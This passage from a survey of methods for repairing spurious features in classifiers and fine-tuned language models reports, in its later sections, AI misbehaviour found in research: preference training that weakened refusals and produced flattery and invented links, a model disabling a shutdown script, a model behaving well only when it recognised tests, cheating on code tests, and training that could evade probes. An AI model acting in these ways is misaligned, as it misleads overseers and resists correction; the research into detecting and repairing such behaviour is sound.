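The developer adds altered copies of existing pictures. She covers the person in 40 copies of pictures that contain both a person and a racket, and covers the racket in another 40. She also pastes a racket into 40 copies of pictures that contain neither, and a person into another 40. Rackets are then equally common with and without people. Covering one object at random in every picture, as an earlier method did, would leave rackets in 62% of the pictures with people and 33% of those without.

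Covering an object leaves a grey box, which could become a new spurious feature. If the developer covered only people, every box would appear in a picture with a racket. In the balanced version, half of the pictures with boxes contain a racket, so the boxes don't help the model predict whether a racket is present. This balancing doesn't work for objects that seldom appear together, because the repair then needs more pictures with neither object, and every grey box is in a picture without a racket.

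Plumb and colleagues repaired all 29 patterns at once by retraining the network's last layer. They measured average precision, which is higher when a network ranks pictures containing an object above those without it. It rose from 46.2% to 47.3% on balanced data and from 38.9% to 41.3% on a separate collection of objects in unusual settings, but fell from 64.1% to 63.7% on the original data. These gains are small, but the method did much better on a single strong pattern, in a network that relied on aeroplanes to distinguish runways from streets. The repair raised that network's average precision on balanced data from 48.9% to 83.2% and lowered it on the original data from 95.0% to 92.8%.

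The main version of this method needs an outline of every relevant object, and it only works if the developer can remove the spurious feature from the image. The engineer could easily cover a tag in the corner of a radiograph, but covering a blur would also cover the joint.

### Describing the fault in a sentence

*Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024) asked people for a short description instead of outlines. A participant sees pictures from one class, divided into those the model classified correctly and those it got wrong, and completes the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ___ in it." A second model, CLIP, then sorts the pictures by how well they match the description. The participant sees how well this separates the first model's errors from its correct answers, and can try other words.

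The system uses the best description to split the training images of that class into two sets, D₁ and D₂, such as waterbirds with and without a forest. It then retrains the last layer to minimise max(L(D₁), L(D₂)), where L is the average loss on a set. Because only the larger loss counts, a model that classifies the common kind of picture well but the rare kind badly still scores poorly.

The study recruited 26 people online who had some programming experience but did not need to know anything about machine learning. They spent an average of 2.7 minutes on each data set. The table gives results for Waterbirds and for recognising blond hair in photographs of faces.

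| Training | Birds: worst group | Birds: average | Faces: worst group | Faces: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 63.4% | 96.0% | 31.1% | 95.4% |
| Labels only, classes weighted equally | 48.6% | 95.2% | 65.8% | 93.4% |
| Descriptions, mean of 26 people | 69.8% | 84.1% | 83.7% | 93.2% |
| Descriptions, best person | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 92.9% |
| Last-layer retraining with group labels | 78.7% | 90.8% | 90.6% | 91.9% |

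On faces, a few minutes of work greatly improved worst-group accuracy with little loss in average accuracy, although weighting the classes equally had already achieved much of that gain without descriptions. On birds, the typical participant raised worst-group accuracy by 6 points but lowered average accuracy by 12. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose each person's description that produced the highest worst-group accuracy, which a developer without group labels could not do.

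The researchers also used the system themselves on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and found 31 faults. For example, the model recognised sliding doors in buildings but not on cars. Retraining raised average accuracy on the difficult pictures from 21.1% to 28.7% and lowered overall accuracy by only 0.2 points.

This method can only repair faults that people can describe in a few words and that CLIP can recognise. The researchers warn that CLIP has limited coverage of medical images, so it might not find the hospital tag. CLIP could also confuse spurious and real features. Some participants typed "seagulls" or "ducks", which describe the birds themselves, so the split could not isolate the background.

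### Correcting a concept in one case

A developer can also design a model so that people can read and change the concepts it uses. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) did this in *Concept Bottleneck Models* with a model that predicts the severity of knee arthritis. Its first part, g, takes a radiograph x and scores ten clinical signs, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. Its second part, f, predicts the severity from those ten scores alone, so the prediction is f(g(x)). One way to train both parts together is to minimise L(severity) + λ Σ L(sign), where λ sets how much weight training gives to matching the signs that radiologists recorded.

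Forcing every prediction through named concepts did not reduce accuracy in grading knees. On a severity scale from 0 to 3, the typical error was 0.418, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. On a task with 200 bird species and 112 attributes, such as wing colour, the error rate was 19.9%, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. It rose to 24.0% when the researchers trained the model's two parts separately. All of these models need training data labelled with concepts, which ordinary networks do not.

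If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can correct that score and the model will recalculate the severity. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections with the recorded signs. Correcting two of the ten reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. But when λ was too small, the scores didn't match their names well, and correcting them made predictions slightly worse.

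A correction like this helps one patient but leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so the next radiograph with the same flaw can produce the same mistake. The bottleneck also doesn't necessarily stop the hospital tag from affecting the prediction. The first part of the model still receives the whole image and could learn to predict a bone spur whenever a tag is present, and ordinary testing would miss this.

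The bottleneck did provide some protection when each bird species had one kind of background in training and another in testing. Its error rate was 48.2%, compared with 62.7% for an ordinary network. Several species share each attribute, so no single background went with "black wings" in training. In the knee data, by contrast, the tag is closely linked to arthritis and therefore probably to its signs.

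### Removing a concept from the whole model

A developer can change the model itself by deleting a spurious concept for every input. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, asked six people to do this with two models that had learned concepts without concept labels. One model's concepts were shown as patches of training images, the other's as words such as "beach". The table shows results on Waterbirds.

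| Repair | Patches: worst group | Patches: average | Words: worst group | Words: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 92.3% | 25.8% | 63.5% |
| Delete the concepts people marked | 74.4% | 92.6% | 13.9% | 61.2% |
| Delete, then retrain as usual | 72.5% | 92.4% | 33.2% | 66.9% |
| Delete, then retrain with new weights | 74.2% | 93.2% | 55.6% | 80.0% |
| The same, plus altered images | 79.4% | 93.7% | 51.9% | 73.6% |

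After concepts were deleted, the word-based model performed worse on its worst group. Enouen and Galhotra suggest this happened because the model had only 10 to 30 concepts and had neglected those describing the birds. Ordinary retraining brought back the spurious feature under other names. For example, after people deleted background concepts such as "beach" and "sea", the model started to use "water".

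The new weights prevent this by making the label independent of the deleted concepts. The system records how strongly each training image activates those concepts, then shuffles the labels to create a comparison set in which concepts and labels are unrelated. A classifier estimates the probability η that an example comes from the shuffled set, and the example's weight is η/(1 − η). In the engineer's data, arthritic knees without a tag make up 2.5% of the radiographs but would make up 25% of the shuffled set, so each gets a weight of 10. Tagged arthritic knees make up 47.5% and get a weight of about 0.53. The four combinations of diagnosis and tag then count equally, without anyone labelling the tags image by image.

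But 25 radiographs would now count as 250, so a few unusual ones could distort the training. The altered images are meant to reduce this problem. They are common cases with deleted concepts pasted or blended in, such as a picture of a waterbird on water with bamboo added. After the full repair, the word-based model's worst-group accuracy still varied widely, with a standard deviation of 16 points. The repair can also reduce average accuracy. On faces, when a language model chose which concepts to delete, worst-group accuracy rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%.

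Sometimes deleting known spurious concepts after training is enough to repair a model. In *CHOQOLATE* (2026), setting their weights to zero worked about as well as leaving them out from the start, on both bird and face data. Group DRO, which uses no concepts, still had the best worst-group accuracy on faces.

### Removing a direction from an existing network

In most networks, which have no named concepts to delete, a developer can look for a direction in the activations that tracks the spurious feature, using examples with and without it. *From Hope to Safety* (2023) describes two ways to use such a direction. One adds the feature's signal to every example during fine-tuning, so that the later layers learn to ignore it. The other suppresses the signal whenever the network makes a prediction, and needs no further training.

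The second method replaces the activations a with a − v(vᵀ(a − m)), where v is the direction, scaled to length one, and m is the average activation for examples without the feature. For example, if v is the first of two coordinates, a is (5, 2) and m is (1, 3), the result is (1, 2). The first coordinate changes to its average for examples without the feature, and the second stays the same. This removes only the spurious feature if the network uses no other information that lies along v.

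*Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) found that this condition often fails. The researchers removed directions for plasters, pen marks and light reflections from networks that classify skin lesions. The direction for reflections also responded to pale skin and white patches, which may matter for the diagnosis. So they also tried removing a direction only when a detector found the feature and the network predicted a class associated with that feature. The table gives accuracy on clean images and on images with an added reflection.

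| Network | Images | No repair | Always remove | Remove conditionally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Clean | 83.3% | 61.0% | 83.0% |
| ResNet18 | With reflection | 50.1% | 45.1% | 50.3% |
| VGG16 | Clean | 79.5% | 63.8% | 79.2% |
| VGG16 | With reflection | 20.1% | 56.8% | 27.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Clean | 85.3% | 51.5% | 84.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | With reflection | 57.9% | 51.7% | 63.0% |

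Conditional removal preserved accuracy on clean images but often did little to improve accuracy on images with reflections, partly because the detector missed some of them. Using only the predicted class as the condition was a better compromise for VGG16, with 78.2% accuracy on clean images and 47.7% on those with reflections. Under either condition, the repair can still remove useful information from the images it is applied to.

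A more basic difficulty in finding a better direction is that the probe used to find it may also rely on features relevant to the task. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, studied methods that train a probe for the unwanted concept and remove the direction it uses. They proved that if the concept is correlated with the label, the probe can use task-relevant features even when the concept's own features would give it perfect accuracy. Training favours a wide margin between the probe's two classes, and the task-relevant features can widen it.

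Suppose a network represents each knee with two numbers, one for the joint (1 if arthritic, −1 if healthy) and one for the tag (1 if present, −1 if absent). A probe that detected only the tag would use the direction (0, 1). Because tags and arthritis usually occur together, the trained probe might use (0.6, 0.8) instead. Removing that direction changes an arthritic knee with a tag from (1, 1) to (0.16, −0.12), and one without a tag from (1, −1) to (1.12, −0.84). The joint's number now depends on the tag, so the repair would make a network that had used only the joint's number sensitive to the tag.

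Some methods repeat the process, training a new probe after each removal. Kumar and colleagues showed that this can eventually destroy all the relevant information and leave the classifier no more accurate than chance. Their result also undermines a common test of whether a model uses a concept, which is to remove the concept and see if accuracy falls. Accuracy may fall because the model relied on the concept or because the removal damaged something else.

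### Suppressing formatting in clinical notes

*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (Mu and Chen, 2026) combines concept removal with fine-tuning. Its models use notes written when patients leave intensive care to predict who will die within 30 days of leaving hospital. The data are 49,832 notes from one hospital, about 1,830 of them on patients who died. A model trained on these notes may use their templates, separators and standard phrases, which can predict death at one hospital without reflecting a patient's condition.

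The method has four steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on activations from 200,000 clinical notes. In the main version it has 8,192 internal features, with 64 active for each token, a word or piece of a word.
2. Show a language model the ten passages that activate each feature most strongly. It describes the feature, puts it in a category and judges whether it relates to mortality.
3. Repeat this labelling three times, and select a feature for removal only if all three runs call it an artifact of formatting or anonymisation that is unrelated to mortality.
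4. Subtract the selected features from the activations, and fine-tune the layers above on what remains.

The selected features respond to things like line breaks, tick boxes and the placeholders that replace patients' names. The subtraction is h − Σ zⱼdⱼ, where h is the activation for a token, zⱼ is the strength of selected feature j and dⱼ is its direction. An inactive feature has a strength of zero, so nothing is subtracted for it. Unlike in the skin-lesion networks, the later layers train on the altered activations and can adapt to them. Anything the sparse autoencoder fails to capture passes through unchanged, which preserves clinical information but also any formatting cues it missed.

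The researchers tested two language models, ClinicalBERT and Clinical-Longformer, and intervened at layer 8 or 11. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with their method, which here uses the standard type of sparse autoencoder. The F1 scores use the cut-off that worked best on validation data.

| Model and layer | AUC: ordinary | AUC: features removed | F1: ordinary | F1: features removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
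| ClinicalBERT, 11 | 0.832 | 0.858 | 0.294 | 0.300 |
| ClinicalBERT, 8 | 0.825 | 0.843 | 0.261 | 0.270 |
| Longformer, 11 | 0.867 | 0.874 | 0.329 | 0.341 |
| Longformer, 8 | 0.856 | 0.852 | 0.279 | 0.309 |

Removing the features therefore reduced accuracy on ordinary notes little or not at all. Three of the four AUC scores rose significantly, but none of the F1 gains was statistically significant. F1 rose much more at a fixed cut-off of 0.5, from 0.176 to 0.279 for Longformer at layer 11. Most of that gain disappears once each model has its own cut-off, so it probably came from better-scaled probabilities rather than better recognition of the patients at risk. Another type of sparse autoencoder reduced the same model's AUC to 0.864 and its F1 to 0.276. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

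Deleting visible formatting from the notes before ordinary fine-tuning is a simpler repair, and in one of four settings it performed almost the same as removing internal features. In that setting, ClinicalBERT at layer 11, it gave an AUC of 0.855 and an F1 of 0.300. In the other three, it lowered the AUC.

The researchers then tested the models, without further training, on 42,548 older notes. For ClinicalBERT, AUC rose from 0.826 to 0.842 at layer 11 and from 0.803 to 0.828 at layer 8. For Longformer, it rose from 0.848 to 0.853 at layer 11 but fell from 0.850 to 0.843 at layer 8. These notes came from the same hospital, and the sparse autoencoders had been trained on records from the same older collection. Mu and Chen say that this is not a test of distribution shift. It is still unknown whether the method helps at another hospital, where the templates would be different.

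They also checked whether the choice of features mattered. For ClinicalBERT at layer 11, removing artifact features improved the results, while removing the same number of mortality-related features made them worse. The choice did matter, but removing useful evidence should hurt the results anyway. Removing the same number of random features would have better tested whether the gain came from targeting artifacts.

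Clinicians did not check the labels, and a feature that looks like formatting may carry real information. For instance, a long list of instructions may mean that a patient needs a lot of care. The language model may also have wrongly labelled some documentation habits as medical. Among the features that most influenced the repaired ClinicalBERT models, the one that pushed predictions furthest towards death described a soft abdomen, which is usually a normal finding and may be such a habit.

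## Guiding language-model fine-tuning with internal features

Mu and Chen's clinical models predicted an outcome that hospital records could confirm. Chatbot developers want answers that are helpful, honest and safe, but no single label records all of that, so they usually rely on preference training. Each example has a prompt and two responses, one labeled "chosen" and one "rejected", and training makes the model more likely to write responses like the chosen one. The labels don't include the reason for the choice, so if the chosen responses also happen to contain more links, the model may learn to add links.

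In the usual formulation, training looks for the model π with the highest average reward r(x, y), minus β times a measure of how far π has moved from the starting model π₀. Here x is the prompt, y is the response and β is a constant. The best solution is:

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Suppose the starting model includes a link in 20% of its answers to some prompt, a link adds 1 to the reward, and β is 0.5. If the answers are otherwise equally good, training multiplies the odds of a link by e², or about 7.4, so the share of answers with links rises to 65%. Most of the experiments below use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which derives the reward from how likely the model is to write the chosen and the rejected response, rather than from a separate reward model.

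### Predicting what preference data will teach

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tried to find such side effects before training, an approach that their company, Goodfire, calls predictive data debugging. They studied Dolci, a public set of about 260,000 preference pairs that the research institute Ai2 used to train its Olmo 3 models. Most of their experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, which they had first fine-tuned on ordinary example answers. The main version of their method has four steps:

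1. Run a sparse autoencoder over both responses in every pair and record which internal features are active.
2. Group features that tend to be active together, because a sparse autoencoder often splits one behaviour into many narrow features.
3. Group pairs whose responses involve similar concepts, ignoring which response was chosen.
4. Within each group of pairs, check whether a group of features is more active on the chosen or the rejected responses, and compare the result with the rest of the data.

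For step 4, a feature scores +1 on a pair if only the chosen response activates it enough, −1 if only the rejected response does, and 0 otherwise. Suppose 1,000 pairs involve crime fiction, and a feature for refusing requests is active only on the chosen response in 50 of them and only on the rejected response in 350. Its average score is (50 − 350)/1,000, or −0.30. If its average on the other pairs is −0.05, the difference is −0.25, so the method predicts that training will make the model refuse less often in crime fiction. The comparison with other pairs matters because chosen responses may activate more features overall if they are longer. The method also discards any difference that changes sign between two halves of the data.

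A second version groups the pairs by prompt. If refusals are more common among chosen responses overall, the model might learn from the data to refuse dangerous requests or harmless requests for advice, and grouping by prompt can distinguish these cases. In both versions, a language model reads examples from each group and writes a description for the developer.

To check the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained the model with DPO and measured how the activity of each group of features changed between its answers to Dolci prompts before and after training. The main method's predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in the actual changes (an R² of 0.9). The prompt-specific version had an R² of 0.58. Many of its groups contained only about 0.1% of the data, or some 260 pairs, which may be too few to change the model noticeably.

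An R² of 0.9 is strong, but the test was fairly favourable. The prompts came from the training data, and the same kind of internal features supplied both the predictions and the measured outcomes. Developers care more about behaviour that a person would notice, which the researchers had to check separately. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* argues that this method is better than asking a language model to read the data, because the language model would have to guess what training will teach. The R² alone is not enough to show this, because the comparison also requires scoring the language model's guesses against the same outcomes.

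### What the Dolci data taught

The main method predicted that training on Dolci would weaken refusals. In some pairs, the chosen response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one declined. Many of these requests were disguised as fiction, such as one asking the model to play a rogue AI that has to find a drug dealer. The effect appeared in the trained model. When a user asked for help with a thriller in which a character had illegally made a handgun fully automatic, the starting model refused, and the model trained on Dolci tried to comply.

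Standard tests confirmed the problem in four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, although the largest was trained on a different preference dataset. After DPO, the models complied with more harmful requests and refused fewer harmless ones, so the training had weakened refusals in general. Their scores on tests of general ability rose, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have seen an improvement.

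The prompt-specific version found stranger behaviours. After DPO, the model praised users who asked pseudo-profound or nonsensical questions about physics. It gave more links in answers about sensitive subjects, and the links were almost always invented. It became better at recognising which benchmark a test question came from. It became more likely to write stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, because the chosen responses in one group of pairs described this vividly and the rejected ones were polite refusals.

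Searching all the data exposed faults that the developers had not suspected, as it did when Lapuschkin and colleagues discovered the padding around aeroplanes. Nobody would have thought to test for the fish stories. The physics problem would also have been easy to miss, because scores on general tests of sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery) barely changed.

### Four ways to change what the model learns

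Bhalla and colleagues describe four ways to keep a model from learning an unwanted concept during training once a developer has found it. The table shows how each could prevent the habit of adding links.

| Intervention | What it changes | How it could prevent extra links |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | The training examples | Remove pairs in which a link seems to explain the choice, or ignore the words that make up the links |
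| Inoculation prompting | The prompts during training | Add "Include plenty of links" to the training prompts, then leave it out when people use the model |
| Activation steering | The activations during training | Push the activations towards "links" during training, then stop |
| Reward shaping | The reward | Subtract points from responses with links |

Inoculation prompting changes the training prompts to ask for the unwanted behaviour. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, give the example of training data in which some programs pass the supplied tests but fail on other inputs. They change the prompts to ask for such programs, so that the model can learn to cheat when asked rather than by default. They found that a prompt works better if it strongly brings out the unwanted behaviour before fine-tuning. Another 2025 paper with the same main title found that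 adding a single system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation, could reduce unwanted side effects.

Activation steering relies on the same idea. If the developer supplies the unwanted concept during training, the model can fit the data without learning to produce the concept itself.

Reward shaping replaces the reward r with:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λs(x, y)

Here s measures how strongly the response expresses the concept, and λ sets the size of the correction. The score s can come from an internal feature, a probe or a direction in the activations. In the earlier example, suppose s is 1 for an answer with a link and 0 for one without. With λ = 1, the correction cancels the reward for links, so the share of answers with links stays at 20%. With λ = 2, including a link lowers the total reward by 1 point, and the share falls to about 3%. A negative λ would encourage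 links. Reward shaping can therefore push a model further than the data would, while filtering can only remove what the model would learn from the data.

The calculation assumes that the reward is a sum of contributions from independent concepts. If useful answers about medical services tend to contain links, a penalty on links may make the model less useful.

Bhalla and colleagues first tested the interventions on faults they had planted. They changed the data for 5% of prompts to teach five traits, including cheerfulness, overconfidence and a habit of mentioning goblins. Without an intervention, the model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to unrelated test questions. The interventions substantially reduced the planted traits, though by different amounts. Their type of filtering ignores individual words, so it worked less well on broad traits such as overconfidence than on the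 goblin habit.

### Repairs on the real data

Reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently made models of different sizes refuse harmful requests more often without also refusing harmless ones more often. It also kept much of DPO's improvement in general ability. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent benefit, so the researchers left it out of the main comparison.

To test how precise the repairs were, they tried to reduce one formatting habit at a time: bold text, emojis, tables, horizontal lines or em dashes. A text search could count all of these, so the results did not depend on another model's judgement. Reward shaping and word-level filtering again did best overall, but reducing one habit usually reduced the others too. For example, a probe trained to detect bold text could instead detect heavy formatting in general. Kumar and colleagues' work on concept removal gives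 a reason to expect this, because a probe can use any feature correlated with its target.

Sparse autoencoder features affected the other habits less, but they also reduced formatting less overall. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder had split each habit into several features, such as bold text in different markup languages, so suppressing only some of them left part of the habit in place.

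The four prompt-specific faults were much harder to repair. For each, the researchers reported their best intervention, which reduced the unwanted behaviour on average. The reduction was statistically significant only for invented links, which were still more common than before DPO.

The researchers removed preference pairs that matched the fish stories, but DPO still made the model somewhat more willing to write such stories. The data for the earlier fine-tuning stage contained a larger group of similar stories, and other preference pairs may have strengthened what the model had already learned from them. When the researchers tried to reduce sycophancy in general, increasing λ only returned it to roughly its already high level before DPO, and very large values damaged general ability. These results suggest that intervening on preference data works best when the data contain a clear signal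 for the behaviour and the behaviour is easy to separate from others.

### Concept ablation and preventative steering

Two methods from 2025 also change a model's activations during fine-tuning. Casademunt and colleagues proposed concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes the directions that represent an unwanted concept while the model trains. The model has to fit the data without using that concept, and it runs normally afterwards. Chen and colleagues proposed preventative steering, a form of the activation steering described above. It adds the direction for an unwanted trait during training and stops adding it afterwards.

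*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods in nine experiments where the training data showed both a wanted and an unwanted trait. In one, the data contained dangerous advice about extreme sports, translated into French. The model was supposed to learn to answer in French without developing emergent misalignment, the side effect of becoming harmful on other subjects.

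Preventative steering and inoculation prompting gave the best compromises among the four existing methods. Concept ablation fine-tuning did worse on average, as did a method that kept the model's outputs on unrelated text close to those of the original model. Three of the experiments used traits that a prompt could not reliably bring out, such as hate speech in a model trained to refuse it. Preventative steering worked well in two of them, and concept ablation did slightly better than inoculation prompting, which was among the weakest methods.

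The same paper introduces a competing method that uses an inoculation adapter, a small set of extra weights that the researchers train to produce the unwanted trait, attach during fine-tuning and then discard. Versions of this method gave the best compromises overall, but results varied so much between experiments that the size of any advantage is uncertain.

A control experiment makes the result more convincing. When the researchers replaced the adapter with random weights of the same overall size, the unwanted trait was about as strong as after ordinary fine-tuning. An adapter trained on an unrelated trait helped in some experiments, but significantly less than the matching one. The content of the intervention therefore mattered here, whereas Shrestha and colleagues' visual question answering networks had improved just as much with random cues.

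Riché and colleagues also found that inoculation prompting can hide an unwanted behaviour instead of removing it. After training, the behaviour sometimes returned when a prompt resembled the one used in training, even if the new prompt said the opposite, such as "You are not a malicious, evil assistant." A developer who tested the model only with ordinary prompts would have missed this. The basic inoculation adapter left no prompts that triggered the behaviour in this way in the main tests, while a more complicated version left several.

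### Using internal features as rewards

Internal features can also supply a reward for behaviour that is expensive to check. A long answer may contain dozens of factual claims, and checking each with a web search is too slow and costly for training that needs a very large number of judgements. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained probes to imitate this kind of check. They used Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model, and about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model with web search, labelled the claims in Gemma's answers as supported or false, and the probes learned to predict these labels from Gemma's activations.

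The system uses four probes. One locates factual claims and another estimates whether each is false. When a claim looks false, the system prompts Gemma to keep, retract or correct it. The other two probes score the retractions and corrections. During training, Gemma's reward is the relevant probe's score multiplied by ratings for legibility and relevance.

Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818. The researchers estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064, about 90 times as much.

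The complete system reduced false claims by 58%, but most of that reduction depended on running the probes while the model answered questions. If the original model would have made 100 false claims, the figures break down as follows:

- **The trained model alone:** 10 fewer false claims.
- **The effect of inserted corrections on later text:** 35 fewer, because the rest of the answer became more accurate or more cautious.
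- **The corrections and retractions themselves:** 13 fewer.
- **False claims remaining:** 42.

A developer who released the trained model without the probes would get 10% fewer false claims. The model made about 63 claims per answer both before and after training, so it did not achieve this by saying less. With the original model, the probes and inserted corrections reduced false claims by about 31%. Much of the benefit of training came from teaching the model to respond better when a probe flagged a claim.

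The probes caught only 56% of the false claims in the trained model's answers. Of those, the model corrected 22%, properly retracted 36% and mishandled 42%. Gemini provided both the training labels and the final scores, so a mistake that Gemini made consistently could look like a success. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand to reduce this risk.

They also compared the probes with a simpler method, asking Gemma to rate its own corrections in words. When each method was used to choose among 256 attempts to deal with each false claim, the attempts chosen with the probes succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. This suggests that Gemma's activations contain information that its ratings don't express well. But only the probes were trained on Gemini's labels, which may explain some of the difference.

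### Whether training spoils the evidence

Using a probe as a reward could make it useless as evidence. Suppose a probe reads from a model's activations whether a claim is false, and training rewards the model whenever the probe classifies a claim as true. The model might learn to make fewer false claims, or it might learn to represent false claims differently, so that the probe no longer detects them. The developer would see the same encouraging readings in both cases. Ferreira and colleagues found a similar failure with explanation penalties, when training changed the attributions it targeted but left most of the computation unchanged.

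Prasad and colleagues tried to prevent this by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. The copy reads what the model in training writes, and the probes read the copy's activations. Training doesn't change how the copy represents a claim, so the model in training can improve its score only by writing different text. The ratings for legibility and relevance discourage odd text that happens to score well.

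After training, the researchers ran the reward probes on the trained model's own activations instead of the frozen copy's, and the rates of successful correction and retraction were essentially the same. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's own account of the work, concludes that changing the model's behaviour was much easier than changing its representations.

This is good evidence that the precaution worked in this experiment. But a model can still learn to write text that a frozen probe scores too highly, for example by making a wrong correction sound specific and confident. The paper includes a failed correction that received a reward of 0.785 out of 1. Training lasted only 360 steps, and Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that further training might change the result.

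Bhalla and colleagues found a case in which training did weaken an internal direction. They tried to strengthen refusals by shifting the model's activations along a refusal direction while it trained on the chosen responses. Afterwards, steering in that direction had less effect on how often the model refused. This weakening was smaller but still present when they recalculated the direction from the trained model. They suspect the model had learned to work around the steering, because many chosen responses complied with harmful requests. Steering on the rejected responses instead weakened the direction less and gave better results.

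As with explanation penalties, a developer can guard against such failures by keeping some probes out of training and testing the model's behaviour directly.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

Methods that use internal features take more work than prompting, so a developer needs to know whether they work any better. In late 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that researchers should judge their tools by performance on concrete tasks and try the simplest methods first. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) presented this as a change of direction for his team, which had previously aimed for a much fuller understanding of how networks compute.

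The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, mostly measuring how accurately the autoencoders could rebuild a model's activations. It later decided that this accuracy was weak evidence of their practical value. For example, the team had expected probes based on sparse autoencoders to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes one of the team's own investigations, in which the researchers used simple methods and did not need to look at the model's activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

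The team still considers sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for. When a developer already knows what to look for, the team recommends collecting examples instead. Bhalla and colleagues' results fit this advice fairly well. Internal features helped them find the fish stories, but when they already knew they were targeting formatting, sparse autoencoders were more precise but did not reduce formatting the most.

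Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions that had some parts fixed or restricted at random values. The table gives the scores they highlight, where higher is better.

| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| How well descriptions of the features match their activity | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| How well a few features detect a known concept | 0.69 | 0.72 |
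| How well features support a targeted change to the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

In a separate test on artificial data with known true features, three of the four types of sparse autoencoder found only 7% to 9% of those features, although all four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. Bhalla and colleagues used one of the three low-scoring types. A feature with a convincing description may therefore not correspond to a concept that the model itself uses.

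This does not invalidate the predictions about Dolci, since a feature can help predict the effect of training without being a unit of the model's own computation. An obvious control would be to repeat the predictions with a partly random sparse autoencoder. If R² stayed close to 0.9, the method would still be useful, but its success would not be evidence that the trained features had captured the model's concepts.

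*RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested steering while models were in use, not during fine-tuning. Across three models, prompting beat every steering method it reported at getting models to follow instructions and at completing the next stage of a task. With Qwen3-8B, for example, one steering method was slightly better than prompting at deciding whether to use a tool, ask for more information or decline (42.0% against 40.5%), but it succeeded at the follow-up only 16.25% of the time, compared with 24.5% for prompting. Steering could also substantially reduce performance on the underlying task. These results show the danger of measuring only the behaviour an intervention targets, though they do not show that steering during training fails.

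### Better behaviour and better predictions

Most of the repairs to language models aim to change behaviour without reducing accuracy, whereas the repairs to image and clinical classifiers aimed to improve accuracy. Bhalla and colleagues, for instance, measured refusals and formatting separately from OLMES, a collection of tests of general ability. Reward shaping improved refusals while preserving much of the OLMES gain from DPO, so that gain did not come from the explanation-guided part of the training. When they used reward shaping to make a model more playful, playfulness rose steadily with the strength of the correction, but the OLMES score fell.

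The reduction in false claims is closer to an improvement in accuracy, but it did not carry over to standard tests. After Prasad and colleagues' training, Gemma's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. Its score on school maths problems rose from 72.3% to 73.0%, and most other scores barely changed. The model had become somewhat more careful about factual claims in long answers, but there was little sign that it knew more. The R² of 0.9 measures how well the researchers predicted what training would change, not how accurate any language model's answers were.

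### How laboratories use these methods in late 2026

Goodfire has gone furthest in offering these methods to other developers. It is building predictive data debugging into Silico, its commercial platform for designing models, and users can apply for early access. Goodfire has an interest in presenting the methods favourably, but it acknowledges that it could not fully remove the invented links or the flattery about physics. It lists better repairs as its first priority and is considering rewriting the faulty examples instead of filtering them.

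In September 2026, Ai2 (2026) described how Goodfire traced the weakened refusals to individual preference pairs using Ai2's public data, training recipes and intermediate versions of Olmo. This kind of work needs unusual access, because an outside researcher with only the finished model can observe that it refuses less often but cannot remove the responsible pairs and retrain it. Ai2 did not announce a change to its own training in that account.

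Anthropic has used internal features to help test models before release. According to Google DeepMind's account of an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become good at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. They found the direction using a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Subtracting the direction made the test more informative but did not retrain the model.

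Anthropic also continues to develop the tools themselves. The May edition of its *Circuits Updates* (2026) reported early work on predicting which features will change a model's behaviour when researchers steer them, and the June edition introduced a new kind of sparse autoencoder. Anthropic asks readers to treat these reports as preliminary.

None of these accounts describes a released model whose developers used internal features as a reward or penalty in training. The clearest result from a production setting is for inoculation prompting, which does not need internal features. Riché and colleagues cite MacDiarmid and colleagues, who reported in 2025 that inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% when models learned to cheat during production reinforcement learning.

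## What the person affected by a decision needs from an explanation

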